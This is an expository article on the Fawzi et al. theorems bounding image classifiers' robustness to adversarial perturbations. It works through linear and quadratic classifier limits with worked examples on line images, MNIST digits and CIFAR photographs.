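# Classifier instability as an explanation of adversarial examples: the Fawzi bounds on robustness, dimension and data

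## What it means for a classifier to be unstable

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "airplane" or "automobile" for a photograph. An adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier give it a different label, and the changed input is an adversarial example. For image classifiers with good test scores, the change is often too faint for a person to see. Alhussein Fawzi and several co-authors treated this as instability, where a small change to the input has a large effect on the output, and proved upper limits on how stable an accurate classifier can be.

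Two papers share the citation "Fawzi et al. 2018", but the first restricts the classifier and the second restricts the data. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2017) assumes two classes, inputs of bounded length and a definite true label for every input. It derives explicit limits for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat, and quadratic classifiers, whose boundaries follow a second-degree equation. It first circulated in 2015, and the printed issue of the journal *Machine Learning* is dated 2018. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018), a NeurIPS conference paper, derives limits for every classifier, with any number of classes, but only when a smooth generator produces the inputs. Such a generator is a function that turns a list of Gaussian random numbers into an image, with similar lists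 giving similar images.

### The 2014 finding

People deliberately fooled classifiers before the term "adversarial examples" was used. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the practice to 2004, when researchers altered spam e-mails to get them past linear filters. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013, usually cited as 2014), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the surprising finding that neural networks could be fooled too. They used an optimiser to search for the smallest change to an image, in Euclidean length, that would produce a chosen wrong label, and succeeded on every image they tried. Their altered photographs for AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, look the same as the originals, but AlexNet labels every one shown in the paper "ostrich".

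The clearest example comes from MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. One small network had a test error of 1.64%. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 1 per pixel, about seventeen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

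The effect does not require depth, since an average change of only 0.062 was enough to make a plain linear classifier, with no hidden layers, misclassify images. It is also not an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the training images into halves and trained one network on each. Perturbations built for the first network and enlarged to 0.1 per pixel made the second misclassify 43% of the images, while Gaussian noise of that size produced an error of 2.7%.

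The same paper has a section on "unstability" that bounds the factor by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, then multiplies these factors. If the product is small, no small change to the input can change the output much. A large product doesn't establish whether the network is stable, and for AlexNet the eight listed factors alone multiply to roughly 800,000. The Fawzi papers instead aim to prove that the stability of an accurate classifier cannot exceed some value.

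### Distance to the decision boundary

In the journal paper, a two-class classifier is a function f that returns a number for every point, and the sign of the number is the label. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. For example, suppose a sheet of paper has red dots at −3 and −1 on a horizontal axis and blue dots at 1 and 3, and the decision boundary is the vertical line through 0, with red on the left.

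The risk R(f) is the probability that the classifier mislabels an unperturbed input:

R(f) = P(sign f(x) ≠ y(x)), where y(x) is the true label.

On the sheet it is the share of dots on the wrong side of the line, here zero. For a single input, the size of the adversarial perturbation is

Δ_adv(x) = the smallest ‖r‖₂ for which f(x)·f(x + r) ≤ 0,

which is the length of the shortest straight path from the dot to the boundary. The four dots have distances 3, 1, 1 and 3. Adversarial robustness, ρ_adv, is the average of these distances over the data, so here it is 2. The end of the path may be any point of the sheet, including one where no real input would ever fall.

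For random noise, imagine a circle that grows around a dot until a fraction ε of its circumference lies beyond the boundary line. Its radius is then the size at which a push in a random direction flips the decision with probability ε. The average of this radius over the data is the random-noise robustness, ρ_unif. With ε = 1/4, the radius is 1.41 times the distance to the line. With ε = 0.01, the value used in the journal paper's experiments, it is only 0.05% larger than that distance. In two dimensions, a random push is therefore almost as effective as a chosen one, so the large gap that Szegedy and colleagues measured must come from the number of dimensions.

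The last quantity, the class distance κ, depends only on the data. It is the average distance from a training point to the nearest training point of the other class. For the four dots the distances are 4, 2, 2 and 4, so κ is 3. This gives a natural scale for ρ_adv. If a classifier classifies two points of different classes correctly, the straight line between them must cross its boundary, so a classifier with no training errors cannot have an average robustness above κ on its training points.

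The definition of ρ_adv does not refer to the true labels. Moving the boundary to 10, to the right of every dot, raises ρ_adv from 2 to 10, but the classifier then calls every dot red and gets half of them wrong. A constant classifier has no boundary, so it is perfectly robust but useless, as Fawzi and colleagues point out in a footnote. Their theorems therefore limit ρ_adv only for a given risk. Szegedy and colleagues used a slightly different average, in which an input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as zero because it needs no perturbation. This average is never larger than ρ_adv, so any upper limit on ρ_adv also applies to it.

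Because ρ_adv is an average, it can also be fairly large when some inputs lie very close to the boundary. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for fitting a boundary, instead maximises the margin, traditionally the *minimum* distance from any training point to the boundary. If the line on the sheet moves from 0 to 0.9, the distances become 3.9, 1.9, 0.1 and 2.1, so the minimum falls from 1 to 0.1 while the average stays at 2. Other measures show more about how the distances vary. Serban and colleagues describe adversarial frequency, the share of inputs within a set distance of the boundary, and adversarial severity, the average distance among those inputs alone. The theorem in the NeurIPS paper is in effect about adversarial frequency.

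The average is still in use. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) build their theory on it under the name "class stability". They give a good reason for measuring distance in the input space rather than how steeply f changes. Multiplying f by a thousand makes it a thousand times steeper but doesn't change any label or any distance to the boundary.

Instability here concerns a fixed classifier whose *input* changes. Algorithmic stability, an older notion from learning theory, concerns how much the classifier changes when the *training set* does, for example when one of a thousand training examples is removed and the classifier is retrained. Neither property implies the other. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same line has perfect algorithmic stability, but the line may run so close to most inputs that small changes to them alter how they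 are classified. An algorithm can also be unstable because changing one example makes it switch between two very different boundaries, even if both lie far from the data and so tolerate small input changes. Fawzi and colleagues set algorithmic stability aside for this reason, and their limits on robustness hold for any training method.

Instability can still come from training itself. According to *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), accurate and stable networks provably exist for many simple problems, yet training a network of fixed architecture on these problems yields one that is either inaccurate or unstable. A limit on a whole family of classifiers is more serious, because no better training method could overcome it.

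### Three definitions of an adversarial example

"Flips the decision" is only one way to define a classifier's failure on an altered input. Let h(x) be the label the classifier gives x, c(x) the true label, and x′ the altered input. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in the literature by what h(x′) must differ from.

| Definition | Condition | Can a perfect classifier have one? |
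|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Yes |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | No |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | Yes |

The three definitions coincide when the classifier labels the original input correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label. Then h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are all the same label, so any of them can be used for the comparison. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider the definitions nearly equivalent in practice, since accurate classifiers and small perturbations come close to meeting both conditions.

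Without those conditions the answers can be far apart. Diochnos and colleagues worked through a case where inputs are strings of random bits and both the truth and the classifier are rules of the form "yes if all the bits on this list are 1". Suppose the classifier's list has 100 bits and the true list has 10. An attacker has to flip about 50 bits on average to change the classifier's answer, but at most 11 to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong. Measuring robustness by prediction change therefore makes the classifier look several times more robust than it is.

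The opposite error is also possible. Suppose that the vertical line through 0 on the sheet of dots is the true border between red and blue. The classifier is then perfect, but a push of length 1 still moves the dot at 1 across the line, changing both the classifier's decision and the true label. This counts as an adversarial example under the prediction-change definition but not under the error-region definition, which gives a perfect classifier infinite robustness. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for that reason. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) does too, but it notes one practical advantage of the rival "constant in the ball" definition, which is that checking it requires the true label of only the original input, not of every point nearby.

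Both Fawzi papers use prediction change, so their theorems put an upper bound on the distance to a different decision, which need not be a mistake. Diochnos and colleagues make this objection to the Gaussian result in the NeurIPS paper. The objection matters less if the bound is far below the distance at which true labels begin to change, because a different decision within the bound is then wrong.

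### Which norm, and how small

Any classifier that uses both labels has a boundary, so a big enough change will always flip the decision. Some changes should flip it, such as redrawing a 4 as a 5. To call a classifier unstable, we therefore need a norm to measure the size of a change and a threshold η below which the true label stays the same. In an appendix to the journal paper, Fawzi and colleagues say a classifier is not robust at x if every point within η of x has the same true class as x and Δ_adv(x), the size of the smallest change that flips the decision, is at most η.

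Three norms are common in work on images. The ℓ0 norm counts the altered pixels, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. These norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives a change with an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a change of size 1 in both norms, which is larger than the first change by ℓ∞ but smaller by ℓ2.

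Fawzi and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm and set the threshold η at κ/10, a tenth of the class distance. With all images scaled to length 1, they found κ = 0.72 for the digits 4 and 5 and κ = 0.39 for photographs of airplanes and automobiles, which gives thresholds of 0.072 and 0.039. They assumed the factor of a tenth without deriving it, so the threshold is best taken as an order of magnitude. They call their linear digit classifier highly non-robust even though its measured robustness, 0.08, is slightly above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the sample, because adding training images can bring an image's nearest neighbour in the other class closer but never move it farther away. Even so, κ/10 is more definite than the criterion in earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues, who used ℓ2 with no formal threshold.

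The choice of norm was disputed at the time. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 paper, had argued for ℓ∞ in a 2015 lecture. On MNIST, an ℓ2 allowance of 3.96 is enough to get from a natural 3 to a natural 7, while an ℓ∞ allowance of 3.96/√784, or about 0.14, is too small to allow the change. The journal paper replies that this compares a huge region with a tiny one. The ℓ∞ region lies wholly inside the ℓ2 region and fills a share of its volume that shrinks exponentially with the input dimension d. For the volumes to be equal, the ℓ∞ allowance would have to be about 0.3. The paper concedes that ℓ∞ is probably still better for digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but it constructs pale images of a basketball and a soccer ball that differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel, where ℓ∞ does worse. It concludes that the right norm depends on the application, which seems fair. A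 limit in one norm is therefore not necessarily a concern in another.

### Concentration of measure and isoperimetry

Both Fawzi papers draw on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. If a set holds half the probability of such a distribution, adding every point within even a small distance of the set makes it hold nearly all the probability. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues express this through the concentration function, which gives, for each distance, the largest probability that can remain outside the expanded set, over all starting sets that hold half the probability.

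Isoperimetric inequalities provide such numbers. The classical version, as *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) recalls, states that the sphere has the smallest surface area of all closed surfaces around a given volume. A small surface area means that a thin extra layer adds little volume. For Gaussian probability, the sets that gain the least from such a layer are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary; *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives a careful account. The growth calculated for a half-space is therefore a lower bound for every other set of the same probability, whatever its shape.

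A point made of 10,000 independent standard Gaussian numbers has a typical length of 100, the square root of 10,000. The points whose first number is negative form a half-space with probability one half. Widening this half-space by 2 gives all points whose first number is at most 2, which have probability 97.7%. So a step of length 2, one fiftieth of the typical length, is enough to reach the half-space from 97.7% of points. The same is true in the plane, but the typical length there is 1.25, which is shorter than the step. As dimensions are added, the typical length grows while the step needed stays the same.

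If a classifier divides this cloud of points into two equal halves, then whatever the shape of the boundary, at least 95.4% of the points lie within a distance of 2 of the half they are not in. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality, which also shows that no boundary does better than a flat one. The NeurIPS paper extends the argument from Gaussian lists to the images that a generator makes from them.

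The argument works only if probability is spread out like the Gaussian cloud. If half of the probability were in one tight cluster and half in another 50 units away, expanding the first cluster by 2 units would add no probability. A boundary midway between the clusters would then be both accurate and robust, whether the space had two dimensions or 10,000.

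## The bound on robustness and its linear case

The limit that Fawzi and colleagues proved on the robustness of linear classifiers applies even to data in tight clusters, because the proof does not rely on concentration of measure. It comes from a general lemma about the score f(x), whose sign gives the label. If a low score always means the boundary is near, the average score limits the average distance to the boundary. For a linear classifier that makes no errors, the average score depends only on the means of the two classes.

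### From scores to distances

Let M be a radius such that every input lies within M of the origin. Assumption (A) requires two constants, τ > 0 and 0 < γ ≤ 1, such that every point x within this radius satisfies

Δ_adv(x) ≤ τ|f(x)|^γ.

On a number line, the score f(x) = x meets this condition with τ = 1 and γ = 1, because the score equals the distance to the boundary at 0. The score f(x) = x³ has the same boundary but is much flatter near it, reaching only 0.001 at x = 0.1. The distance is then the cube root of the score, so γ = 1/3. The constant τ adjusts for the units of the score, so rescaling f does not change the final limit on robustness.

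Work on certified defences uses the reverse inequality. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) studies 1-Lipschitz networks, whose score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If such a network gives an image a score of 0.5, the boundary is *at least* 0.5 away, which guarantees robustness. Assumption (A) with τ = γ = 1 would guarantee vulnerability instead, by putting the boundary *at most* 0.5 away. Both inequalities hold when the score equals the distance to the boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of 1-Lipschitz networks, describes "signed distance classifiers" built to have this property.

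Many functions satisfy Assumption (A). As Fawzi and colleagues note, mathematicians have proved inequalities of this form since the work of Stanisław Łojasiewicz in 1961. They hold on any bounded region for analytic functions, which a power series describes near every point. They also hold with γ = 1 for piecewise linear functions, which include many neural networks. These results show that suitable constants exist but often don't give their values, which are needed to calculate a numerical limit on robustness. Fawzi and colleagues worked out the constants for linear and quadratic classifiers and left deep networks for future work.

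### The proof of Lemma 1

Let p₁ and p₋₁ be the shares of the two classes in the data, E₁f and E₋₁f the average scores within each class, and ‖f‖∞ the largest absolute score anywhere within the radius M. Lemma 1 states that any classifier satisfying Assumption (A) has

ρ_adv ≤ 4^(1−γ) τ (p₁E₁f − p₋₁E₋₁f + 2‖f‖∞R)^γ.

The proof has five steps.

1. Divide the inputs into four groups by true class and predicted label. Then ρ_adv is the sum, over the groups, of the group's probability times its average distance to the boundary.
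2. Use Assumption (A) to replace each distance with τ|f(x)|^γ, which is at least as large.
3. Move the exponent outside the average. Because γ is at most 1, the average of |f|^γ in a group is no larger than the average of |f| raised to the power γ (Jensen's inequality). A probability P is also no larger than P^γ. A group with probability P and average absolute score s therefore contributes at most τ(Ps)^γ.
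4. Add the groups. For a fixed total, the sum of four such powers is largest when the four numbers are equal, which gives the factor 4^(1−γ). The four products Ps add up to E|f|, the average absolute score over all the data, so ρ_adv ≤ 4^(1−γ) τ (E|f|)^γ.
5. Bring in the true label y, which is 1 or −1. If the classifier is right about an input, |f| equals yf. If it is wrong, |f| equals yf + 2|f|. The average of yf over the data is p₁E₁f − p₋₁E₋₁f. The wrongly labelled inputs have probability R and scores no larger than ‖f‖∞, so the extra 2|f| adds at most 2‖f‖∞R.

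The division into groups is unnecessary. Applying Jensen's inequality once to all the data gives ρ_adv ≤ τ(E|f|)^γ, without the factor 4^(1−γ). That factor is 1 for linear classifiers, where γ = 1, but it needlessly doubles the bound when γ = 1/2.

The sheet of dots from the previous section shows where the lemma is loose. The red dots are at −3 and −1 and the blue dots at 1 and 3, so M = 3. Suppose the boundary is the vertical line through 2, and the score is the horizontal position minus 2. The blue dot at 1 is on the wrong side, so R = 1/4. The distances to the line are 5, 3, 1 and 1, so ρ_adv is 2.5. The average score is 0 for blue and −4 for red, which gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. The mislabelled dot has an absolute score of 1, so its exact correction is 2 × ¼ × 1 = 0.5. This brings the total to 2.5, which matches ρ_adv. The lemma instead uses the largest absolute score within the radius,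 which is 5, and gives a bound of 2 + 2 × 5 × ¼ = 4.5. With the line at 0 there are no errors, and the lemma gives the exact value of 2.

The lemma can also give a trivial bound. Suppose a classifier's score is always either 1 or −1, and both labels occur within the radius M. No point in this region is more than 2M from a point with the other label, so Assumption (A) holds with τ = 2M and γ = 1. The expression in brackets then equals 1 whatever the risk, and the lemma gives ρ_adv ≤ 2M, which already follows from the distance between points.

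### The linear theorem

A linear classifier has the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each coordinate of the input, and b is a constant called the intercept. The distance from x to its flat boundary is exactly |f(x)|/‖w‖, so Assumption (A) holds with τ = 1/‖w‖ and γ = 1. Writing m₁ and m₋₁ for the class means, Lemma 1 becomes

ρ_adv ≤ [w·(p₁m₁ − p₋₁m₋₁) + b(p₁ − p₋₁) + 2‖f‖∞R] / ‖w‖.

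Fawzi and colleagues then removed w and b from the right-hand side. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of w with another vector is at most the product of their lengths. The intercept can be no larger than M‖w‖, since otherwise the boundary would miss the data entirely and every input would get the same label. It follows that ‖f‖∞ is at most 2M‖w‖. The result is

ρ_adv ≤ ‖p₁m₁ − p₋₁m₋₁‖ + M(|p₁ − p₋₁| + 4R).

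If the classes are equally common and the intercept is zero, ‖f‖∞ is at most M‖w‖, and the limit is tighter:

ρ_adv ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖ + 2MR.

This limit has a mean term, half the distance between the class means, and a risk term, 2MR. If the classes are equally common and the intercept is nonzero, the risk term is 4MR. The general version is weak when one class is much more common than the other. A 90/10 split adds 0.8M to the limit, even though no input can be farther than M from a boundary through the origin.

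For an accurate classifier with a flat boundary, the theorem means that the average distance to the boundary can't exceed half the distance between the class means. In the earlier example of two tight clusters 50 units apart, the limit is about 25, and a flat boundary midway between the clusters reaches it.

The limit depends on the classifier only through its risk, and it has no term for the training method or the sample size. The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs within the radius M, including one made up of exactly the training images, for which R is the training error. More data can raise the limit only by changing the means or the risk.

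The limit also does not depend explicitly on the input dimension d, though d can affect M and the distance between the class means. For example, replacing every pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples d and doubles the length of every image. The limit and the distance between the class means also double, so both stay the same relative to the length of the images.

The theorem sets a ceiling, and an accurate linear classifier can be far below it. The Cauchy–Schwarz step loses nothing only if w points along the line between the class means, as it does for the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each input the label of the closer mean. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) call the angle between w and this line the deviation angle, δ. With equal classes and no errors, the lemma's calculation gives an exact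 formula:

ρ_adv = ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖ cos δ.

An angle of 60 degrees therefore halves the robustness. Tanay and Griffin also show that the angle can be large without much effect on accuracy. In their example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the inputs. If that direction is perpendicular to the line between the means, cos δ can fall from 0.99 to 0.16.

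### Vertical and horizontal lines

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with square images of d pixels, each containing one bright line on a dark background. The line is vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They add a small amount a to the brightness of every pixel in the vertical images and subtract it from every pixel in the horizontal ones. With 5 × 5 pixels, there are ten such images, five in each class. A person would sort them by the direction of the line, but the overall brightness also reveals the class.

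A linear classifier can use the brightness by adding up the pixels:

f(x) = (sum of all pixels)/√d − 1.

A vertical image has √d line pixels of brightness 1 + a, and its other pixels have brightness a. The pixels add up to √d + da, so the score is √d·a. For a horizontal image the score is −√d·a. The classifier therefore has zero risk for any positive a. Its weights all equal 1/√d and form a vector of length 1, so the absolute value of each score is the image's distance to the decision boundary, and ρ_adv is √d·a.

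No other zero-risk linear classifier is more robust. Each pixel's brightness averages 1/√d + a over the vertical images and 1/√d − a over the horizontal ones. The class means therefore differ by 2a at every pixel and are 2√d·a apart. This makes the mean term in the bound √d·a, which equals the classifier's robustness.

With the paper's values, d = 25 and a = 0.02, this limit is 0.1. Subtracting 0.02 from every pixel is enough to move a vertical image to the boundary, although the pixels on its line have a brightness of 1.02. Every vertical image is 2.84 from every horizontal one, so the class distance κ is 2.84 and the κ/10 threshold is 0.28. The limit is well below this threshold, so for these images the theorem proves that every error-free linear classifier is unstable by the paper's criterion.

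If the offset a is zero, the class means coincide and no linear classifier can separate the classes. For any positive a, a linear classifier can be perfectly accurate, but its robustness is only proportional to a. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that robustness measures the strength of the concept a classifier has learned, and that brightness is a weak concept here. On 2 × 2 images, a quadratic classifier that uses the direction of the line is much more robust.

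The limit rises steeply once a classifier makes mistakes. For the 5 × 5 images M is 2.28, so one error among the ten images raises the limit from 0.1 to 0.1 + 4 × 2.28 × 0.1, or about 1.0. Fawzi and colleagues compared the limit with the exact trade-off, which they found by trying every way a flat boundary can divide the ten images. The two are equal at zero risk. At higher risks the limit is above the exact value, but they judged it "reasonably close".

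Tanay and Griffin designed two classes of images whose means are far apart. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. The means differ by 1 at each of the 5,000 pixels in the right half, so the mean term is ½√5,000, or about 35. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class classified new images perfectly. Its weights were near zero on the left half and nearly equal on the right half. This puts the boundary at a distance of about 35 from every image, so the classifier is as robust as the theorem allows. Moving an image to the boundary turns its right half mid-grey, which a person would also find ambiguous. A linear classifier with 10,000 input coordinates can therefore be stable.

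### The bound on digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues trained linear SVMs on the digits and photographs for which they had calculated κ. The digits were 2,000 MNIST training images, shifted at random by up to three pixels in each direction, and the photographs were 1,000 small colour images from CIFAR-10. Every image has length 1, so M = 1. They measured robustness on the training images, so the training error is the right value for R.

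They reported the mean term and the measured robustness but did not add up the full limit. The table includes that total, and the rows marked "calculated" are derived from their figures.

| Quantity | Digits 4 and 5 | Airplanes and automobiles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean term | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Training error, R | 4.8% | 14.5% |
| Risk term, 2MR (calculated) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Limit with zero intercept (calculated) | 0.24 | 0.35 |
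| Limit with an intercept, equal classes (calculated) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Measured robustness, ρ_adv | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Class distance, κ | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Threshold, κ/10 (calculated) | 0.072 | 0.039 |

The limit with zero intercept is probably the relevant one. Fawzi and colleagues fitted the linear SVMs with LIBLINEAR, which leaves out the intercept by default, and they do not mention changing this setting.

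The measured robustness is about a third of the limit for digits and a ninth for photographs. For photographs, the risk term makes up more than four fifths of the limit of 0.35. This limit is almost as large as the class distance of 0.39, so it barely restricts a classifier with this many errors. Allowing an intercept raises the limit to 0.64, well above the class distance.

Most of the risk term comes from the crude last step of the lemma, which treats every mislabelled image as if it could be as far from the boundary as the radius allows. Mislabelled images are more likely to be close to the boundary. Suppose that they are, on average, no farther from it than images in general. They then add at most 2Rρ_adv instead of 2MR, and rearranging the inequality gives

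ρ_adv ≤ mean term / (1 − 2R).

This is about 0.15 for digits and 0.08 for photographs, roughly twice the measured values. The extra assumption is plausible, but Fawzi and colleagues neither make it nor test it.

Even this tighter limit does not meet the paper's own standard for proving instability. In their appendix, Fawzi and colleagues say that the theorem certifies a classifier as non-robust if the limit is at most κ/10. The mean term alone is about twice this threshold for digits and one and a half times it for photographs, so even a linear classifier with no errors would not meet the condition. They call the linear digit classifier's instability "not surprising" given the theorem, because the mean term is small. This is a fair rough explanation, but the evidence that this classifier is unstable comes from measuring its robustness.

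The theorem proves that any linear classifier that made no errors on the training images would have an average robustness of at most 0.14 for digits and 0.06 for photographs, less than a fifth of the class distance in each case. At least half of the digits would then be within 0.28 of the boundary, because at most half of a set of distances can be twice their average or more. The theorem does not show that such a classifier exists. It also gives no lower limit on robustness, so a large distance between the means doesn't guarantee that a trained classifier will be stable.

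The measurements also suggest that the digit classifier could have been more robust. With a zero intercept, ρ_adv is at least the mean term times cos δ, so cos δ can be no more than 0.08/0.14. The weight vector is therefore more than 50 degrees from the line between the class means. Some of that tilt may be necessary for accuracy, but the rest comes from how the SVM fits its boundary, and a limit on all linear classifiers can't explain that part.

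Fawzi and colleagues expect the mean term to be small in many practical tasks because images within a class vary so much. A digit can appear in many positions and shapes, so averaging its images produces a blur, and the blurs of two classes look more alike than two sharp digits do. Their random shifts probably strengthened this effect. They also point out that few practical systems apply a linear classifier directly to pixels. More often, it is applied to features computed by an earlier stage. The theorem still holds in feature space, but a short distance there may correspond to a long or a short distance between images.

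### Accurate classifiers outside the linear family

The lemma can also limit the robustness of classifiers with boundaries of any shape. If the score is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, assumption (A) holds with τ = γ = 1. If the classes are also equally common and the classifier makes no errors, ρ_adv is exactly half the difference between the two average scores. Von Berg and colleagues include a proof that a signed distance is 1-Lipschitz. According to Béthune and colleagues, the largest difference in average score that any 1-Lipschitz function can achieve is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the classes. This is the smallest average distance that the inputs of one class would have to move to match the distribution of the other class.

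The robustness of every error-free classifier is therefore limited to half the Wasserstein-1 distance, and that of an error-free *linear* classifier is also limited to half the distance between the means. The distance between the means is never larger than the Wasserstein-1 distance and can be far smaller. In the 5 × 5 line images, every vertical image is 2.84 from every horizontal one, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 2.84 and the general limit is 1.42, fourteen times the linear limit of 0.1.

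A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image, achieves this value. A change shorter than half the distance to the other class can't make an image of that class the closest one. By the same argument, its average robustness on its training images is at least κ/2, which is 0.36 for the digits and about 0.2 for the photographs. Both figures are more than twice the linear mean terms, but they apply only to the training images, where this classifier makes no errors. They don't show that it would be accurate on new images.

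In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that robustness need not reduce accuracy much when the boundary can take any shape. They measured accuracy by how far a classifier's regions differ from those of the most accurate classifier possible. Training for robustness to changes of size ε shifts the regions by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if that classifier's boundary is regular enough. They contrast this with earlier proofs, for simple families of classifiers, that accuracy and robustness are incompatible.

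## Whether more flexible classifiers are more robust

On the 5 × 5 line images, the best error-free linear classifier has a robustness of 0.1, while a boundary of another shape can reach 1.42. Fawzi and colleagues conclude from cases like this that adversarial instability comes from classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. A family of classifiers is more flexible if it can produce more complex boundaries. A task is difficult for a family if the classes differ little in the statistic that the family can use. For linear classifiers that statistic is the class mean, so two classes with nearly equal means are hard for a flat boundary but may be easy for a curved one.

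### The limit for quadratic classifiers

The simplest curved boundaries come from quadratic classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues study those with the score f(x) = xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per pixel. The score is the sum of A_ij·x_i·x_j over all pairs of pixels, so unlike a linear score, which weights each pixel's brightness separately, it depends on which pixels are bright together.

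The general lemma requires a bound on the distance to the boundary in terms of the score. Rotating the axes turns the score into a sum of squares weighted by the eigenvalues of A. Some eigenvalues must be positive and some negative, or every input would get the same label. Suppose an input x has a positive score f(x) and the most negative eigenvalue is −ν. Moving x away from the origin along that eigenvalue's axis by √(f(x)/ν) lowers the score by at least f(x), so the boundary is at most that far away. The same argument works for negative scores. Assumption (A) therefore holds with γ = 1/2.

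The theorem also requires that the largest positive eigenvalue and the most negative one differ in size by a factor of at most K. The limit is then

ρ_adv ≤ 2√(K‖p₁C₁ − p₋₁C₋₁‖∗ + 2M²KR).

C₁ and C₋₁ are the second-moment matrices of the two classes. The entry in row i and column j is the average of x_i·x_j over the inputs in the class. ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which for a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The nuclear norm here corresponds to the distance between the means in the linear theorem. It is the largest gap between the two classes' average scores, each weighted by the class's share of the data, that any matrix A can produce if none of its eigenvalues exceeds 1 in absolute value.

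The square root covers the whole expression, since doubling the brightness of every image doubles all distances but quadruples the second moments. For the same reason, the risk term should contain M². Fawzi and colleagues write M, which makes no difference for their photographs and digits because those images have length 1. The 2 in front of the root is the lemma's avoidable factor 4^(1−γ).

### Two quadratic classifiers for the same images

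Line images of 2 × 2 pixels show that second moments can differ between classes even when the means do not. When the brightness offset a is zero, the class means are again equal. But the two pixels of a column are both bright in one of the vertical images and in neither of the horizontal ones, so their average product is ½ in the vertical class and 0 in the horizontal class. When a is positive, the means are 4a apart and the nuclear norm of C₁ − C₋₁ is 2 + 8a.

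Number the pixels down the left column and then down the right. Fawzi and colleagues use the classifier

f_quad(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄,

which adds the products within columns and subtracts those within rows. The expression factors into (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), the brightness difference along one diagonal times the difference along the other. The offset cancels in both brackets, so the score is 1 for vertical images and −1 for horizontal ones whatever the value of a.

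An image reaches the quadratic classifier's boundary when the two pixels on one diagonal are equally bright. The smallest change that does this darkens one pixel by ½ and brightens the other by ½, and its length is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The new image has one bright pixel, one dark one and two grey ones, and a person couldn't tell which way its line runs either. With a = 0.05, as in the paper's illustration, the best linear classifier has a robustness of 0.1, a seventh of the quadratic classifier's. Every vertical image is 1.43 from every horizontal one, so no error-free classifier could have an average robustness above 0.714, and the quadratic classifier is within 1% of that limit.

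The quadratic family also contains much worse classifiers for this task. One of them has the score

g(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)² − 2(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²).

The classifier g labels all four images correctly for any offset a between 0 and 1, and it meets the theorem's conditions with K = 1. But it relies on the offset, and for a = 0.05 its robustness is only 0.07, which is a tenth of f_quad's and lower than the linear classifier's. A training method based only on accuracy would therefore not favor f_quad over g.

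If one family of classifiers contains another, its most robust member at a given risk is at least as robust as the smaller family's. This doesn't determine which member training will produce. Fawzi and colleagues accept this, and in the journal version they stress that their result doesn't make every quadratic classifier more robust than every linear one. They say only that it suggests robust classifiers exist in flexible families. An earlier version made the stronger suggestion that adversarial examples are harder to find for more flexible classifiers. A survey of defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020), still reports the paper as suggesting that adversarial examples are harder to find in deeper models.

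### Limits too high to matter

For the digits and photographs from the linear experiments, Fawzi and colleagues calculated robustness limits of 1.4 and 0.87 for quadratic classifiers that make no errors. The mean terms in the linear limits were 0.14 and 0.06, so at first sight quadratic classifiers could be ten times as robust.

Classifiers can't use most of that room. Both quadratic limits are about twice the class distance κ (0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs), and no classifier without training errors can have robustness above κ on its training images. The digit limit is also too high because the score xᵀAx is zero for an all-black image, so the boundary passes through that image and is at most 1 away from every image of length 1. Removing the avoidable factor of 2 would bring the limits down to 0.70 and 0.44, about the same as the class distances. The limits also assume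 K = 1, the smallest possible value, and any imbalance between the extreme eigenvalues raises them.

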